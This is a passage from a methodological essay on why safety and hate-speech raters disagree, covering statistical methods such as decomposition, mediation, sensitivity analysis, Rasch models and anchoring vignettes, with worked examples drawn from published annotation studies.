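The other studies handled this problem differently. Homan and colleagues gave each rater a separate intercept, which may be one reason they found no clear effect of race or gender alone. Goyal and colleagues entered the rater's identity number as a covariate, but their test of the whole model had only three degrees of freedom, too few for separate intercepts for hundreds of raters. If the true standard error were three times as large, as in POPQUORN, the small toxicity gap between the control and LGBTQ pools would no longer be significant. The gap for threats between the control and African American pools would remain significant unless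 the error were about eight times as large.

A rough calculation for DIVE, again assuming a correlation of 0.2, gives standard errors of about 0.011 for the gender comparison and 0.017 for the comparison of Black and White raters. Both gaps are more than four standard errors from zero for harm to self, but slightly under two for harm to others. The difference between Gen Z and Gen X is far too small to distinguish from chance, although Rastogi and colleagues report significant age differences.

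Permutation tests are another way to deal with repetition. The researcher shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters, keeps each person's labels together, and recalculates the gap thousands of times. If random groups often produce a gap as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence of a difference between the groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested their index this way.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues applied the method to men's and women's labels in four datasets, none of them about safety. Raters judged the emotion in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of posts, and whether a writer was committed to a statement. Charts of the labels appeared to show gender differences in all four datasets, but nearly all of these were no larger than shuffling could produce. The exception was in the sentiment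 task, where men chose the milder options, such as "somewhat positive", more often than women. Biester and colleagues chose what to test in that task after looking at the chart, which makes a chance finding more likely.

Their null results are not equally informative. The sentiment data came from 736 men and 744 women, so a null result there makes a large difference in agreement unlikely. Only six people rated the headlines. Six people can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme split would occur by chance one time in ten.

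### Who labels which items

Rater intercepts do not help if different groups receive different items. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone calls 10% of mild comments and 50% of harsh comments unsafe. If one group receives 80% mild comments and 20% harsh ones, and another group receives the reverse, the first will call 18% unsafe and the second 42%, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from which comments each group received.

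Item intercepts reduce this problem but may not remove it. A random intercept for items assumes that an item's baseline is unrelated to who labels it. When each item has only a few labels, the model cannot estimate the item baselines well, and part of the difference between items can be counted as a difference between groups. If only one group labelled an item, the data contain no direct comparison between groups for that item.

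One of the interactions that Maurer and colleagues found in Measuring Hate Speech appears to be an accident of this kind. It linked Hindu raters to comments with many words that the software could not classify, such as slang, misspellings and words in non-Latin scripts. When Maurer and colleagues looked at these comments, they found that more Hindu raters than usual had happened to receive them, and had tended to call them not hateful. Each comment had about four raters, so there were few other raters to compare the Hindu raters with. The interaction may therefore not mean that Hindu raters judge informal or multilingual writing differently.

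Such accidents happen easily because requesters usually release items in batches. If a batch goes to whoever is online, time of day or country can influence who labels what. Maurer and colleagues could not adjust for batches because none of their four datasets included batch information. They also warn that some items may reach only raters from majority groups, even if the pool as a whole matches the population.

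Random allocation prevents systematic differences in the items that each group receives. Rastogi and colleagues shuffled the 1,000 images separately for each of the 30 groups and divided them among that group's raters. Each group therefore saw nearly the whole set, with images assigned to its members at random. Any remaining imbalance is random, and a suitable standard error accounts for it. The groups may still differ in education, attention and how their members entered the pool, because random allocation balances only the items.

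In the third round of DICES, every rater labeled every conversation, which removes the allocation problem but uses labels inefficiently. That round produced 36,400 overall labels from 104 raters, and DIVE produced 31,980 responses from 637. If the within-rater correlation were 0.2 in both, the DICES labels would be equivalent to about 510 independent labels for estimating a group gap, and the DIVE labels to about 2,950. The DICES design is better for studying individual conversations, because all 104 raters judged each one.

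### How much of the variation belongs to raters

A cross-classified model also estimates how much baselines vary between raters and between items. These estimates can be read as showing how much of the disagreement raters cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides variation in labels into four parts: the difficulty of the item, each rater's stable tendencies, temporary conditions such as tiredness, and differences in how raters interpret the same item.

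They tested the scheme on 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same raters reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. This is not a safety task, but few datasets have repeated judgements of this kind. Chew and colleagues analysed three outcomes and obtained these variances:

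| Outcome | Variance between items | Variance between raters | Other variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between labelling rounds |
| A rater later rejects their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 | Not estimated separately |
| A reviewer accepts a label | 0.94 | 1.16 between reviewers, 0.02 between those who gave the labels | 0.23 between pairs of raters |

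The first two rows cover the same people and sentences, but items account for more of the variance in the first and raters for more in the second, because the rows define an error differently. In the last row, the raters differed greatly in how readily they accepted a label, but their own labels were about equally acceptable. The variance between pairs shows that some raters accepted certain colleagues' labels more often than their general habits would predict. Chew and colleagues read this as a sign of shared interpretations, but note that two raters might also agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

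Four people are too few to measure how much raters vary in general. The standard deviation between raters in the second row is 1.19. Even if the model's estimates of the four baselines were exact, and the baselines were a random draw from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for that standard deviation would run from about 0.7 to 4.4.

A variance share is not a causal effect, however large the sample, because it depends on which items the researcher chose. In a hypothetical example, the variance is 1 between raters and 4 between items, so raters account for a fifth of the combined variance. If the researcher keeps only borderline items and the variance between items falls to 1, the raters' share rises to half, even though no rater has changed their judgments. DIVE and POPQUORN both favoured items that people were likely to disagree about.

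The raters' share also combines several causes, which Chew and colleagues say may include expertise, ideology and conscientiousness. They did not measure these. The raters' share also differs from the share due to demographic groups, since two people of the same age, race and gender can have very different baselines. In Homan and colleagues' analysis, the baselines of raters and conversations accounted for 59% of the variation without demographic information. Adding race, gender, age, education and the labelling round brought the total to 60%. The added variables accounted for 28% by themselves, but that figure includes the effect of the round, and the conversations also changed between rounds.

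Most importantly for separating raters from tasks, a factor that stays the same for everyone in a study accounts for none of the variance in its labels. In the earlier invented example, new instructions added 12 points to the share of items that pool P called unsafe. If a study covered pool P under the old instructions alone, the instructions would account for none of the variance and the raters could account for much of it.

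## Whether measured values explain the gap

To test whether values explain a label gap, researchers have to measure raters' values, because neither the gap nor a rater's baseline is enough to show that values affect the labels. They usually use a questionnaire, then estimate how much of the gap is associated with differences in the answers. The two standard methods for this estimate are decomposition and mediation analysis. Both require the same strong assumption before the result can be interpreted as an effect of values.

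### Splitting the gap

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition divides a gap between two groups into a part associated with a measured characteristic and a part that is not. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a version for categories in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published versions for regressions in 1973, in studies of wage gaps.

Kitagawa's version applies to the earlier invented example, in which 30% of pool P and 40% of pool Q held strict views. In both pools, strict raters called 30 percentage points more items unsafe than other raters. The difference in views therefore accounts for 0.10 × 30 = 3 points of the four-point gap. The remaining point is the difference between raters in P and Q who hold the same views, and it equals the gap-closing estimand.

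The regression version can handle a score instead of categories. The researcher first fits a separate line for each group:

average label in P = a(P) + b(P) × V(P)

average label in Q = a(Q) + b(Q) × V(Q)

V is the group's average score on the value questionnaire. The slope b is the rise in the label that goes with one more point on the questionnaire, and a is the intercept. Subtracting the first line from the second and rearranging gives:

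gap = b(P) × [V(Q) − V(P)] + {a(Q) − a(P) + [b(Q) − b(P)] × V(Q)}

The first term is the "explained" part, and everything in the curly brackets is "unexplained". Here are new invented figures for the two pools, with labels from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very offensive) and a questionnaire score from 1 to 5:

| | Pool P | Pool Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Average value score | 3.7 | 4.2 |
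| Slope | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Intercept | 0.16 | −0.48 |

With P's slope, the explained part of the 0.30-point gap is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or a third. This estimates how far P's labels would rise if its raters had Q's scores. With Q's slope, the explained part is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, or two thirds, which estimates how far Q's labels would fall if its raters had P's scores. Because the explained share depends on the slope, researchers who report it also need to state whose slope they used.

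The unexplained part of the gap contains everything the questionnaire missed, including other values, so it is not "the effect of culture" either. Careless answers also add to it. If 30% of the variation in scores within each group is random noise, the estimated slopes will be about 30% too small, and the explained part will shrink with them.

### Values as a mediator

Mediation analysis treats values as a step between group and label. The researcher estimates the difference in labels between the groups, then the difference in value scores, and then regresses labels on both group and score. If the slope of labels on score is the same in both groups, the mediated part of the gap is the difference in scores times that slope. With a common slope of 0.3, the example would give 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, half the gap, and decomposition would give the same answer.

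The methods differ mainly in what their results mean. A decomposition can simply describe how the gap relates to the scores. A mediated effect is defined in terms of potential outcomes, as the average change in a rater's label if their background stayed the same but their values changed from those a P upbringing would have produced to those a Q upbringing would have produced. Nobody can observe that change, and it is doubtful that it counts as a causal effect under Holland's rule.

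Either result can be read causally only if, among raters in the same group with the same measured characteristics, nothing unmeasured affects both values and labels. Online harassment could be one such cause, since someone who has been abused may come to care more about protecting others and may also recognise abuse faster. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 US raters how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, and experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of high ratings. A study that did not measure this experience could attribute some of its effect to values. Randomly assigning items or instructions would not solve the problem, because the raters' values would still not be randomly assigned.

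### Moral values in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) ran a mediation analysis on D3CODE, the dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues called D3. Raters from 21 countries in eight regions each scored 40 comments for offensiveness. They then responded to 36 statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which scores each person from 1 to 5 on six concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

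On a scale from 0 to 4, the average offensiveness score ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere to 1.19 in the Arab countries. The regional differences remained after separate adjustments for age, gender and socio-economic status. Two of the six concerns, care and purity, were significant mediators, with average mediated effects of −0.034 and −0.007 points respectively. Because each effect is a single figure for all eight regions, it does not show how much of any particular gap the concern explains, but both effects are small compared with the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regions.

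Within a country, a one-point increase in the care score was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the offensiveness score. At that rate, average care in the Arab countries and the Chinese cultural sphere would need to differ by 2.8 points to account for the gap between them, on a scale that spans only four points. The slope was steepest in the Arab countries and negative in the Chinese cultural sphere, so the share of the gap that care explains depends heavily on which region's slope one uses.

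Davani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that moral values matter far more than region, partly because differences between individuals made up 39.5% of the variance in labels, against 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. But that 39.5% includes everything that distinguishes one rater from another, not just values.

Their other reason is a regression that splits each rater's care score into the country's average and the rater's deviation from it. The coefficient was 0.14 (p < 0.001) for the deviation and 0.27 (p = 0.087) for the country average. Davani and colleagues interpret this as a weaker role for the country average, but its coefficient is nearly twice as large and is just imprecise, because there are only 21 countries. A rough 95% interval for it runs from −0.04 to 0.58. For purity, both coefficients were 0.05.

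A companion paper on the same raters gives a different impression. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) grouped the raters into six clusters by their moral scores. For each cluster and region, they calculated the group association index, which is above 1 when members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The index was significantly above 1 for six of the eight regions but only one of the six clusters. That cluster had the highest index of all, 1.46, while another was significantly below 1, at 0.75. In general, coming from the same region predicted agreement between two raters better than having similar moral scores.

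Members of one cluster, mostly from the Indian cultural sphere, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, agreed most with all six kinds of statement on the questionnaire. They may hold all these values strongly, or they may tend to choose high numbers on any scale. That habit would also raise their offensiveness scores, so it would affect both the measured values and the labels.

### Attitudes close to the label

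Attitudes about the content being rated are much more strongly associated with the ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 US raters judged 15 social media posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters then answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Black raters found these posts more offensive than White raters did, by 0.30 standard deviations.

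Raters' racist beliefs are associated with about 26% of the variation in their average scores for these posts (the squared correlation). Race is associated with about 1%, partly because only 13% of the raters were Black. With equal numbers of Black and White raters, the figure for race would be about 2%.

Sap and colleagues report only associations, which do not establish that beliefs explain the gap between Black and White raters. That would require a decomposition using the difference in beliefs between the two groups and a slope for each group. The belief scale is also very close to the rating task, because it measures, among other things, denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts plays down anti-Black racism. Rating that post inoffensive expresses nearly the same opinion that the scale measures, so part of the correlation may come from measuring one opinion twice.

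The relevant attitude also changed with the content. For swearing, the strongest correlation was with traditional values (0.25). Black and White raters did not differ detectably in how offensive they found posts in African American English, and racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with calling those posts racist. A values questionnaire that accounts for a gap on one kind of item may therefore be useless for another.

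General questionnaires did less well in Li and colleagues' study, which measured life values, moral foundations and empathy as well as demographics. Together these accounted for 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, although much of the variance came from differences between the requests, which no rater trait could explain. Adding combinations of traits raised the figure to 6.9%. But the larger model had 24 predictors for 100 people, and 24 random predictors would account for about a quarter of the variance in 100 raters' average ratings. The model also had no rater intercepts, so its significance tests are unreliable. Maurer and colleagues included rater intercepts in their analysis of POPQUORN, and suggest this may be why no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own.

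### When raters answer the questionnaire

Davani et al. and Sap et al. both asked raters about their values after the labelling. This order is safe for questions about race or age, which labelling cannot change, but labelling can change how people describe their values. Someone who has just called twenty comments offensive may agree more strongly that people should comfort those in distress, in order to appear consistent. The labels would then partly cause the value score, and the slope would overstate how much values influence labels.

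Asking about values before labelling has the opposite risk, since questions about compassion may make raters stricter. In *MFTCXplain* (2025), a hate speech dataset with moral annotations, raters completed a moral questionnaire before they began. A study could randomly assign half its raters to each order and compare the slopes. Asking about values weeks earlier, in a survey that did not mention labelling, would be better still. Neither step would remove the influence of earlier causes that affect both raters' values and their labels.

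### Values inferred from a country

Some studies assign values by country instead of asking each rater. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) grouped the raters from eight safety datasets into cultural zones, which political scientists drew up largely from the World Values Survey. In six of the datasets, adding the zone improved a model that already included demographics and separate baselines for raters and items.

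One of the six was PRISM, in which people from many countries rated replies in their own conversations with chatbots (p = 0.012). But adding raters' zones reduced the unexplained variance between raters by only 1.1%. Because each rater judged a different conversation, the result may partly reflect what people in different zones chose to talk about.

In DIVE, each rater judged a random share of one common set of images. The rater's zone improved the model when it was the only rater characteristic included, but gave no significant improvement once the model also included age, gender and ethnicity (p = 0.58). Ethnicity may have captured most of the same information, because all the raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and their zones came mainly from their countries of birth.

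Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of values, because zones also differ in language, law, schooling and the local market for online work. Conclusions at this level can also depend on a single country. In Davani and colleagues' data, raters in countries culturally closer to the United States gave lower offensiveness scores, but the association was significant only when China was excluded.

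### Predicting a label and explaining it

A rater's past labels are usually the best predictor of their next one. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual labels in five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations. Some versions received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received an identity number, which let the model learn from that person's other labels. Demographics improved the predictions slightly, and the identity number improved them much more. Giving the model both made no substantial difference compared with the number alone.

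The small improvement from demographics came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data, so the combination worked like an identity number. Demographics gave no consistent gain for raters who shared a common profile, and neither demographics nor identity numbers helped for raters whose labels were not in the training data. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) had found a similar result with 5,002 raters of toxic comments. When a model had access to each rater's past labels, it did no better with real demographic groups than with randomly shuffled ones.

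Demographics can improve predictions under some conditions. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split a hate speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. The gains were largest when raters mostly agreed about the training comments and often disagreed about the test comments. In one favourable case, real demographics raised a ranking accuracy score from 64.7 to 66.0 (chance is 50), while shuffled demographics gave 64.5.

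A gap between groups can be real even if knowing a rater's group barely helps predict their label. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group call an item unsafe. That gap of ten percentage points could matter a great deal to a developer, but knowing a rater's group would raise the accuracy of guessing that rater's label only from 50% to 55%.

Past labels reflect everything stable about a rater, so predicting later labels well from them also doesn't show that values are the cause. If a rater misreads the instructions and always judges the user's words as well as the chatbot's, their earlier labels will predict their later ones very well because of that misreading.

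In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a rater's labels and describe the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other labels. In the four largest datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the past labels. They predicted labels better than demographics did in every dataset except a survey of political opinions.

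On DICES conversations, sorting raters into just two profiles kept 60% of that information. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm. These descriptions summarise how the raters label without explaining why. A rater who misread the task or clicked "safe" to finish sooner could also receive the first profile. Sorensen and colleagues call the profiles guesses about underlying values, and testing them would require a measure of values that did not come from the labels.

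### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No study can measure every common cause of values and labels, but a researcher can calculate how strong an unmeasured one would have to be to remove a result. VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding proposed the E-value for this purpose in 2017. It starts from a risk ratio, RR, which divides the rate in one group by the lower rate in another:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

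In the invented pool P, strict raters called 61% of items unsafe and the others 31%, so the risk ratio is 1.97 and the E-value is about 3.35. A hidden cause could account for the whole association if it was 3.35 times as common among strict raters and made an "unsafe" label 3.35 times as likely. If either of these associations was weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

For regressions, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced the robustness value in 2020. It is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden cause would have to explain, both in the value score and in the label, to bring the coefficient to zero. "Remaining" means after allowing for the measured variables and, in the case of the label, for the value score as well. With r as the correlation between score and label after adjustment for the other measured variables:

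f² = r² / (1 − r²)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For example, Sap and colleagues found an unadjusted correlation of −0.51 between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings. Before rounding it is −0.513, so r² is 0.263 and f² is 0.263 / 0.737 = 0.357. The robustness value is ½ × (√(0.127 + 1.428) − 0.357), or about 0.45. To account for the whole correlation, a hidden cause would have to explain about 45% of the variation in beliefs and 45% of the remaining variation in ratings.

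For comparison, political leaning had a correlation of −0.37 with the same ratings, so it explained 14% of their variation. A hidden cause that explained 14% of the remaining variation in ratings would also have to explain about 72% of the variation in racist beliefs to remove the result.

Statistical significance can't replace this calculation. In a regression on the average labels of 4,309 raters, the number in D3CODE, a coefficient that just reached p = 0.001 would have a robustness value of only about 5%.

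A high value does not rule out a hidden cause that strong. An obvious candidate in Sap and colleagues' study is a general attitude to race that shapes both questionnaire answers and ratings of the posts. If it accounted for 51% of the variation in each, it would produce the whole correlation, even if the specific beliefs on the scale had no influence on the ratings.

Both calculations also assume that values come before labels, so they don't correct for any effect of labelling on the questionnaire answers. Nor do they account for who becomes a rater. If people who hold strict values and are quick to see harm tend to refuse the work, the slope among those who stay will differ from the slope in the population, even if nothing causes both values and labels.

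## Different judgements or different use of the scale

Raters differ in how they turn a judgement into one of the options on the screen. Two raters may find a reply equally harmful, yet one ticks "very harmful" and the other "slightly harmful". Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others prefer the ends of a scale whatever the question. If such habits are more common in one group, they can make the groups' labels differ even when both groups see the same harm.

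*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) cites the economist Amartya Sen's comparison of Indian states. People in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is poor, report some of the least. Taking these health survey answers at face value would lead to the wrong conclusion that people in Bihar are healthier.

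Measurement invariance means that people who are equal on what a question measures have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A question without this property shows differential item functioning. The term comes from educational testing, where equally able pupils from different groups may have unequal chances of answering a question correctly. Labels usually measure the comment, so researchers ask whether different raters would give the same labels to equally harmful comments.

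### A threshold for every rater

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus was designed for a model that estimates each rater's threshold. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk label 50,070 social media comments. For each comment, a worker answered ten questions, on matters from respect and insult to violence and genocide. The many-facet Rasch model describes the answers like this:

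log[p(n, i, j, k) / p(n, i, j, k − 1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives comment n answer k on question i, rather than the answer one step less hateful. The right side has four terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ(n) | How hateful comment n is |
| δ(i) | The difficulty of question i. It takes a more hateful comment to get a "yes" about genocide than about insult |
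| α(j) | The severity of rater j, meaning how much it takes before the rater picks a more hateful answer |
| τ(k) | The extra difficulty of moving up to answer k from the answer below |

High severity therefore means fewer hateful labels, the reverse of everyday usage, in which a strict rater objects to more.

The model can compare two raters only if shared comments connect them, directly or through other raters. Otherwise, a rater who happened to receive mild comments would seem to have a high threshold. Each rater therefore labelled six comments from a common reference set and 20 others chosen to span the expected range. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, so chance error accounts for little of the variation between them. But the median rater finished in 49 minutes, and a severity estimate from one sitting may partly reflect the rater's mood that day.

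A simplified version with two answers, safe and unsafe, and one question of zero difficulty shows what severity does. The formula becomes log[p / (1 − p)] = θ − α, where p is the chance of "unsafe". Here are invented figures for two raters:

| Item | θ | Severity −0.5 | Severity +0.5 | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −3 | 8% | 3% | 5 |
| Midpoint | 0 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| Extreme | +3 | 97% | 92% | 5 |

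The first rater's odds of choosing "unsafe" are 2.7 times the second's in every row, but the gap in percentage points is five times as large at the midpoint as at either end. This gap can therefore differ between two sets of items even if the raters have not changed. New instructions can also change it, even if they shift both raters' log odds equally. A researcher would then find an interaction between rater and instructions in percentage points but not in log odds.

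The model does not show why one rater is more severe than another. Suppose a rater sees every comment as s units more hateful than the average rater, and has a threshold for objecting that is c units higher than average. Only the difference, α = c − s, affects the labels. A rater who sees comments as more hateful can therefore have the same severity as one who objects to less hateful comments.

### A shift on every comment or only on some

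Comparing a rater's labels across different kinds of comment gives more information. In this invented example, all comments are at the midpoint and raters belong to group A or group B:

| | Comments about A | Comments about B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on all comments: A raters | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Shift on all comments: B raters | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Shift on own-group comments: A raters | 62% | 38% | 50% |
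| Shift on own-group comments: B raters | 38% | 62% | 50% |

A general habit of giving high ratings could produce the first two rows but not the last two, because it would affect both kinds of comment. An own-group shift must depend on the content. Raters may care more about insults to their own group, or recognise more of them. The shift also disappears from the overall averages, so a study that reports only those would not show it.

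In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) looked for own-group shifts in the corpus. They estimated each rater's severity on comments about white people and subtracted the same rater's estimated severity on comments about Black people. A positive result, or "lean", means the rater more readily finds hate in comments about Black people.

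Among 4,276 raters who had labelled both kinds of comment, the median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters (p = 0.00013). Sachdeva and colleagues convert these into odds ratios of 1.42 and 0.97. The zero point is a convention because each of the two fits separately estimates how hateful its comments are, so the meaningful figure is the difference of 0.38 between the groups. For a borderline comment, this difference corresponds to about nine percentage points. One sentence of the paper reverses the results by describing both groups as more lenient towards comments about themselves.

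A second analysis covered eight racial categories. Most groups rated comments about their own group as more hateful, and the evidence was clear for white raters (p = 0.0001) and Black raters (p = 0.0007). For Asian and Middle Eastern raters, p was about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for eight tests. Latinx raters showed no clear shift despite a large sample. Unlike the first analysis, this one did not account for each rater's general tendency to rate high or low, so it probably overstates the evidence.

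The lean also differed by politics, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not detectably by income or education. Liberals leaned further than conservatives towards finding hate in comments about Black people, so belonging to the targeted group is not the only influence. The two sets of comments also differ in more than their target. Showing raters the same sentence with only the group's name changed would separate their reaction to the target from their reaction to particular slurs.

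Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, tested whether white raters and raters of colour responded to different wording in the corpus's comments about people of colour. The difference explained only about 1.9% of the variance left by the rest of their model, and they treated 44,813 records as independent. Their outcome measure may also be unsuitable, because Kennedy and colleagues' model gives each comment one hate speech score that all its raters share. If Ostrowicki and Plisiecki used that score, their result reflects which comments each group labelled, not how the group judged them.

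### Testing for invariance

Another approach treats each answer as a measure of the rater's own judgement of a post:

answer = intercept + loading × judgement + error

The loading is how strongly the answer responds to the judgement. Researchers require more and more of this formula to be equal across groups, and check at each step whether the model fits worse. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, did this with 170 raters, one hateful post and one neutral post. The raters responded to statements such as "This post encourages violence", and the final model used 13 of them. These are the results for younger and older raters:

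| Level of invariance | What must be equal | p |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements reflect which judgement | Starting point |
| Weak | Also the loadings | 0.36 |
| Strong | Also the intercepts | 0.82 |
| Strict | Also the amount of random error | 0.00003 |

The table does not support Sang and Stanton's conclusion that older raters express different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. Comparing two groups' average judgements requires strong invariance, and the test found no violation of it. The failure at the strict level means one group's answers scattered more around their judgements. But only 27 raters were outside the youngest age band (18 to 33), so the test could easily have missed a real difference in intercepts.

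Sang and Stanton split the raters at the median of each personality trait and again found failures mainly at the strict level. More and less conscientious raters may also have had different intercepts for the statements about violence (p = 0.047), but this was one of many comparisons.

Language models fail such tests in more ways. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the corpus's questions. With comment scores and question difficulties fixed at the values from human raters, the models' severities ranged from −1.27 to −0.18. All nine were below the median human rater's severity, so the models flagged comments more readily than that rater.

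However, a single severity value does not describe the models well. All nine flagged more than their severity predicted on the overall hate speech question, but they generally flagged less than predicted on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, about 65% of human raters said a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. Raising the models' thresholds to match people's would bring their answers closer to people's on the hate speech question but move them further away on dehumanisation.

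Severity also depended on the task framing. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, most models became more severe, and the odds of a more hateful answer fell by a factor of up to 1.84, though the effect was clear for only four of the nine models. Because a language model doesn't retain earlier queries, a researcher can collect its labels under both orders as if it were seeing the item for the first time, which is impossible with a person.

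All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted. The models belong to no religion, so a rater's threshold can shift with the target of a comment even if the rater belongs to no group. However, the apparent shift may come from the comment scores, which human raters assigned. If those raters underrated hate against Muslims, models that judged it correctly would show the same pattern.

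### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed a way to measure how each person uses a scale. In one of their examples, respondents rate how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then use the same scale to rate several invented people, described in short vignettes. All of these people lack clean drinking water, but one supports an opposition candidate who is about to win, while another cannot vote and suffers in silence. The researcher then replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position among that respondent's ratings of the invented people.

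In labelling, reference conversations could serve as the vignettes. Suppose three raters score three such conversations and a new reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The figures are invented:

| Rater | Mild | Moderate | Severe | New reply | Position of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Between moderate and severe |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between moderate and severe |
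| Third | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Between mild and moderate |

The first two raters put the reply in the same position, although they gave it different scores. The third rater gave it the same score as the first but judged it differently.

The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the options in the same way for the vignettes and for the answer that needs correcting. It would fail if people who feel inferior to the characters applied a stricter standard for "a lot of say" to themselves than to the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees each vignette as showing the same level of what is being measured, apart from random error. It would fail if some respondents thought a vignette was about influence through elections and others thought it was about personal connections.

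*Slipping anchor?* proposes tests of both assumptions. Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested response consistency in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They asked people to describe and rate their own health, and later to rate vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. If response consistency holds, the two ratings should match.

Response consistency is more plausible in labelling than in health surveys, because the vignette and the item are both texts by or about other people. Vignette equivalence is less plausible. If a reference conversation mentioned lynching and Black raters found it more harmful than White raters did, the correction would treat that judgement as a habit of using the scale and remove it. The reference conversations should therefore avoid content the groups are likely to judge differently, though such content may be hard to identify in advance.

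Written explanations also give information about what a label means. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) converts a rater's choice among four categories and their explanation into a score from 0 to 100. Two ratings in the same category can then get different scores if the raters gave different reasons. Agreement between raters stayed about the same after the conversion. This result does not show whether the conversion removed differences in scale use. Writing explanations also takes raters time, and people cannot always report accurately how they reached a decision.

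### When the threshold is the value

Correcting ratings with vignettes or Rasch models removes general differences in raters' thresholds. But some raters object to more content because they believe that people should have to put up with less abuse. That is an opinion about what a chatbot should be allowed to say, which may be what a developer is paying raters to provide.

In the earlier invented example, most of the gap between pools P and Q came from Q's larger share of strict raters. A Rasch model would record their strictness as low severity, and subtracting severity would remove most of the gap, including the part due to values.

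Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for such differences because there is no correct label to deviate from. They regard greater sensitivity as desirable when it protects targeted groups and suggest that raters from the majority should learn to match it. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) also fits a Rasch model and interprets the number for each rater as a tendency to flag hate speech rather than an ability to detect it.

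Whether to adjust depends on what the labels are for. Adjusting helps when the aim is to rank comments by hatefulness, because each comment in the corpus has about four raters, and one that happened to draw four severe raters would otherwise look too mild. If the aim is to decide how much to remove, the answer depends largely on the raters' thresholds. A developer can serve both purposes by keeping the severities and reporting them by group. Kennedy and colleagues gave the severities to their automated classifier as an input so that it could account for the rater's threshold.

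Comparing a rater's answers across questions can help distinguish habits in using the scale from values. In the corpus, the most hateful option comes first on the question about respect and last on the question about insult. Someone who always chose the last option would look lenient on the first question and severe on the second, so this habit would not explain low severity across all ten questions. A researcher could also ask raters how formal or how long each comment is. High scores there as well would suggest a habit of scoring high, while high scores only for harm would suggest that the rater sees more harm or tolerates less of it.

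### Rules inferred from labels

A severity rating is a single number, so it does not show what a rater objects to. In May 2026, Oesterling and colleagues introduced Annotator Policy Models to try to infer this from the labels. A language model lists safety-relevant concepts, such as "ammunition", in a set of texts, and the researchers merge near-duplicates. This left 483 concepts for BeaverTails, a public dataset. Software then records which concepts each text contains.

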